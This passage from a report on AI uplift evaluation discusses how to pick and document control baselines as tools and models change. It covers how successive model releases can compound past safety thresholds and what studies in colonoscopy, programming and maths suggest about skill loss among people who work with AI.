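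Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter to a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier, because by 2026 many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately and would have made a poor comparison group. Using the earlier year makes hidden AI use less likely, but anything else that changed during the year could also affect the comparison. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI, and they found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption. Developers still chose when to adopt, perhaps because they were about to start a large project, so the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

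Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Their results fit a model in which AI's output is a poor substitute for that work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. At that level, even an endless supply of free code would increase the number of releases by only a limited amount. The same pattern could also appear if people write a lot of code for less valuable projects that they never intend to release.

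Under Kwa's simplest model, 17.3 times as many lines would imply 17.3^0.5 = 4.2 times as much output if these developers had spent half their time coding, but they made only 1.3 times as many releases. The comparison isn't exact, because each release might contain more or better features, and Anthropic's researchers don't work like the average GitHub developer. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about inferring output from lines of code.

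The number of releases doesn't measure value either, since released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues also examined four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for open-source software. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps now fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data can't distinguish the two. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own use. The technician's laptop dashboard, for example, wouldn't appear in these figures, so the company would have to find out for itself whether anybody opens it.

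## Keeping the baseline fair as people and systems change

The service desk's baseline of 60 tickets resolved per 100 comes from technicians working without the agent in one year. Two years later, the baseline may be wrong because the tools technicians would otherwise use have improved, or because the technicians have become better or worse at working unaided. The vendor may also have updated the agent, in which case the measured uplift applies to a version nobody runs any more.

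One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 pointed out that a control group always has some technology. Programmers had autocomplete before they had GitHub Copilot, so Copilot's uplift depends on which older tools the control group keeps. Another practitioner described a "boiling frog" problem. If the baseline rises a little with every study, each new model seems to add little, and people can miss how much capability has grown in total.

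The interviewees talked about users getting better with AI, not about users losing the ability to work without it. One thought that a complete novice would show little uplift today but might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. A trial measures how well people use a model now, but whether it is safe to release also depends on how well they will use it after years of practice. Another interviewee complained that people often confuse the two.

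An interviewee planning a cybersecurity study found that a model had started to refuse more requests under the same name, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. An update like this doesn't always ruin a trial. Suppose the desk's agent resolves 70 tickets per 100 until an update halfway through the trial and 80 afterwards, while technicians resolve 60 throughout. The average uplift of 15 points is a valid estimate for the agent as it changed during the trial, but the version the company would keep has an uplift of 20. Analysing each half separately gives each version's uplift, with a standard error about 1.4 times as large as the average's. The problem is worse if only some offices receive the update and nobody records which, because the analyst then can't tell which version produced which results.

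### Frozen, current and previous-version baselines

An evaluator who compares models over several years can choose among three baselines. A frozen baseline gives the control group the tools available at a fixed date, such as "2023-level online resources". A current baseline gives them whatever people would use today without the new model. A previous-version baseline gives them the developer's previous model.

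Suppose a developer takes extra precautions if a model multiplies novices' success at a difficult laboratory procedure by more than 1.5. In this invented example, 40.2% of novices succeed with the new model:

| Baseline | Novices who succeed | Ratio for the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: online resources from 2023 | 20% | 2.01 |
| Current: the tools novices would choose today | 30% | 1.34 |
| Previous version: the developer's last model | 35% | 1.15 |

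The current figure is below the previous-version figure because some novices would choose a tool weaker than the developer's previous model. Only the frozen baseline triggers the precautions.

The frozen baseline shows how much more novices can do than in 2023, and it stays the same between releases. This suits a rule that should apply once people's total capability passes a certain level. But it doesn't show how much of the gain people could get without the new model. If today's tools already take novices to 32%, a new model that also takes them to 32% has a ratio of 1.6 against the frozen baseline, even though releasing it adds nothing.

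A baseline becomes harder to test over time because websites change, search engines add AI-written answers, and people recruited in 2026 have habits that people in 2023 did not. The evaluator could reuse the original control group's results, but the comparison would no longer be randomised.

The current baseline estimates the effect of releasing this model while everything else stays available. A developer needs this estimate to decide whether withholding the model would prevent harm, but it does not capture the accumulated effect of many releases. If three developers each offer a model that adds little to what the other two provide, each can correctly say that its own release makes little difference, although novices have far better help than before the three releases. The estimate also depends on the other models staying available.

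A developer can use a previous-version baseline, like the one in METR's pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to judge whether its last safety assessment still roughly applies. This comparison leaves out everything the previous version had already added.

### Five small steps

The new model in the example could be the fifth in a series in which every version multiplies the success rate by 1.15:

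| Version | Novices who succeed | Ratio to predecessor | Ratio to 2023 resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 resources | 20.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 23.0% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 26.5% | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 30.4% | 1.15 | 1.52 |
| 4 | 35.0% | 1.15 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 40.2% | 1.15 | 2.01 |

No version's success rate comes close to 1.5 times its predecessor's, so a developer that compares each version only with the previous one never takes the extra precautions. Compared with 2023, the third version already passes the 1.5 threshold, and the fifth has twice the success rate.

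The ratios multiply because the middle terms cancel:

(Y_1 / Y_0) × (Y_2 / Y_1) × … × (Y_5 / Y_4) = Y_5 / Y_0

Y_0 is the success rate with the 2023 resources, and Y_1 to Y_5 are the rates with versions 1 to 5. The cancellation works only if Y_1 measures the same thing in the study that tested version 1 and in the study that used version 1 as the baseline for version 2, so the tasks, users and conditions have to stay comparable.

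Suppose users learn to write better instructions between the two studies, so that 25% succeed with version 1 instead of 23%. Version 2 raises this to 28.75%, again 1.15 times as many. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.32, but the success rate has risen from 20% to 28.75%, or 1.44 times. The product leaves out the gain from users' better instructions. Changing the tasks between studies can distort the product in either direction, as can lengthening the time limit or turning off a safety filter.

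Ratios also have to shrink as scores approach 100%. If novices had started at 60%, five successive increases by a factor of 1.15 would take them to an impossible 121%. Smaller ratios for later versions could therefore come from easy tasks rather than slower progress.

Errors accumulate too. If each ratio of 1.15 has a 95% interval from about 1.05 to 1.27 and the five studies are independent, the interval for the product runs from about 1.6 to 2.5. Testing the fifth version directly against the original baseline avoids multiplying the ratios, if the evaluator can still recreate that baseline.

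### How safety reports word the reference point

AI developers use safety frameworks to set out which capabilities would require extra precautions, and system cards to report tests on a particular model. These documents often don't define the baseline clearly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that many capability thresholds refer to increasing people's capabilities, or to automating expert-level work, without specifying whether the people in the baseline have AI. In the invented example, the same result could therefore count as 2.01 or 1.34.

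A baseline can change even when its written definition stays the same. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* quotes a definition in which human uplift studies compare access to a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". The status quo changes every year, and an internet search may now begin with an AI-written answer. Two studies run three years apart could both follow this definition and give their control groups very different help.

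*STREAM* covers fixed tests of AI models, but some of its requirements are also useful for trials with people. It asks developers to name the exact model version and the safety measures active during the test. If they have no human baseline, it asks them to provide and explain another comparison point. Its summary checklist doesn't include the date of that comparison point, which a reader would need to tell whether it was frozen or current.

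The standard also reviews earlier criticisms of model reports. Some reports describe scores as "above human average" without specifying how expert the humans were, and some companies have compared new models with competitors' outdated scores. Using outdated scores makes a model look better, just as using an old control group does.

### Whether unaided skill declines

If technicians lose skill because the agent does the work, the desk's unaided performance today no longer shows how it would have performed if it had never had the agent. The most direct evidence on skill loss among experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as they work.

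*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

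The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in sex ratio and in how often they had sedation. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for several differences and still found a decline, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain. It isn't clear whether the later patients were randomly assigned to be examined with or without AI. Workload may also have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

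A later trial in Norway found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The figures are the share of examinations in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

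| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last, but the trial doesn't rule out a loss. The 95% interval for the experienced doctors extends from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, and such a fall would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The phases also came in a fixed order, and the less experienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about 17 months after the first, so ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did no more than 25 examinations in the last phase.

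The two studies measured different outcomes in doctors with different levels of experience, so they don't directly contradict each other. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, relies on the Polish study for this question and treats it as an early signal. Together, the Polish and Norwegian results make a loss of skill among experienced doctors possible but not established.

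The studies of programmers mostly measure whether people learn less when AI helps them. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new task with or without AI. Those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and didn't finish the task significantly faster. The developers hadn't known the material beforehand, so this is evidence of skill they didn't gain rather than skill they lost. A technician who learns a new system mostly through the agent could have the same gap.

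AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people. Access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who asked the assistant to explain ideas kept their gains, while people who had it write text for them lost theirs. However, participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain why only some kept their gains.

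The largest set of experiments, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the method can matter. Liu and colleagues gave people fraction problems, with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar, and removed the AI without warning for the last three. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of those three, compared with 74% for the control group.

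But the researchers had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. A weak participant with AI could solve three by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group but only 3% of the AI group, so the control group's average rose. The second experiment tested everyone without AI first and used those results to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%, P = 0.019).

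Even in the better experiment, the effect varied with how people used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. These groups had similar scores beforehand but weren't randomly assigned. The session took about 15 minutes, so the result shows an immediate drop but is little evidence of what months of work with an agent would do. The control group also got practice by solving the earlier problems alone, which could explain part of the gap.

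*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped at the time, but the researchers detected neither a later loss of skill nor any lasting learning. Whether AI leads to either in customer service, the closest of these fields to the service desk, is still unknown. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), which reports a field experiment at Alibaba, leaves both questions to future research.

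### What a decline does to measured uplift

Suppose technicians resolve 60 tickets per 100 without the agent and 75 with it. After a year, they still resolve 75 with it, but only 54 when they have to work alone. The measured uplift rises from 15 points to 21 even though the agent is no better than before:

75 − 54 = (75 − 60) + (60 − 54) = 15 + 6

The extra 6 points come from the technicians' lost skill. If the managers want to know the effect of switching the agent off tomorrow, 21 is the right answer. If they want to know what the company gained by deploying it, the baseline has to branch before deployment and the answer is 15, assuming the technicians would otherwise have kept their skills. A report that presents 21 as the agent's contribution counts the loss of skill it caused as a benefit.

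The uplift can rise even when the desk's results get worse. If technicians with the agent also drop from 75 to 72 because they catch fewer of its mistakes, the measured uplift is 72 − 54 = 18, three points more than in the first year, even though the company resolves three fewer tickets.

Measured uplift shrinks when technicians learn from the agent. If its explanations teach them enough to resolve 66 tickets alone, up from 60, and they still resolve 75 with it, the measured uplift falls from 15 points to 9. The agent has still added 15 points since deployment, and the company would keep 6 of them if it stopped using the agent.

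The same issue could affect randomised trials whose control groups have already worked with AI. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for colonoscopy. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. In the extreme case that every control group's detection rate had fallen by 6 percentage points through earlier AI use, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be only 2 points. Zhou considers the idea hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. Trials can help by reporting their doctors' earlier use of AI.

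An analyst also can't work out people's unaided skill from the results they achieved with AI. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that predictions based on assisted performance overestimated how well people who had used AI would do alone. Using the desk's logs from its year with the agent would probably lead to a similar overestimate, so someone has to observe the technicians working without the agent.

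### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping an old version of the agent in working order lets evaluators compare it directly with a newer one. The archive has to include the instructions, tools and safety filters as well as the model. For models that vendors host, Paskov and colleagues suggest that the vendors guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label versions clearly and give researchers secure access, which wouldn't require public release. Archives need computing power and maintenance, and running old software with known security faults is risky. Evaluators also can't recreate the users of that time, who had less practice with AI.

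A few technicians can serve as a long-term control group that receives every new tool except the agent. They provide a current baseline and keep their skills. Comparing their results with those of agent users on days when those users work without the agent shows whether the users have lost skill. But detecting a fall from 60% to 54% with 80% power takes about 1,060 tickets in each group. If the control group handles 50 tickets a month, its technicians will have to go without the agent for at least 21 months.

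Giving the same tasks to new participants every year keeps the ratios comparable. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noted that researchers can't simply rerun a study with people as they would a benchmark, because each repetition needs new recruits. Sharing tasks between organisations would spread the work of writing them, but might also draw researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. Tasks also become less useful over time. A test of password resets becomes irrelevant once employees log in with fingerprints, and a model trained on published tasks may have seen the answers. Evaluators can keep some tasks private and replace a few at a time, running old and new ones side by side for a year.

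Reporting both a frozen and a current ratio would have shown the 2.01 and the 1.34 in the laboratory example. If the evaluator tests both control conditions at the same time, three equal groups need 50% more participants than two. Reusing old results for the frozen baseline avoids recruiting the extra group, but it again means comparing different people in different years. The developer should state beforehand which ratio triggers its precautions, because otherwise it can pick the more convenient one after seeing the results.

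None of these restores skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that trials list possible harms in advance, including skill atrophy and over-reliance. For the service desk, this would mean deciding before deployment when to test technicians without the agent and how large a decline would lead the company to act.

### What a report must state

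A later evaluator needs enough detail to rebuild the control condition, or at least to judge how far a new one departs from it. These items would do that for the service desk:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reference point and its date | Current baseline, March to May 2026 |
| Comparator | Technicians with at least two years' experience |
| Tools allowed and banned | Administrator console, archive of past fixes and web search; no AI chatbots or AI-written search answers |
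| System tested | Exact model version, instructions, permissions and safety settings, with the date of every change |
| People | Number, recruitment, training, past use of AI, and time since they last worked without it |
| Tasks | How the evaluator chose them, with copies or a secure archive |
| Conditions | Time limit, number of attempts, pay and access to colleagues |
| Scoring | Ticket resolved within two working days and not reopened within a week |
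| Results | Success rate in each group with its interval, as well as the difference and ratio |
| Link to earlier studies | Which tasks, users and conditions changed since the last version's test |
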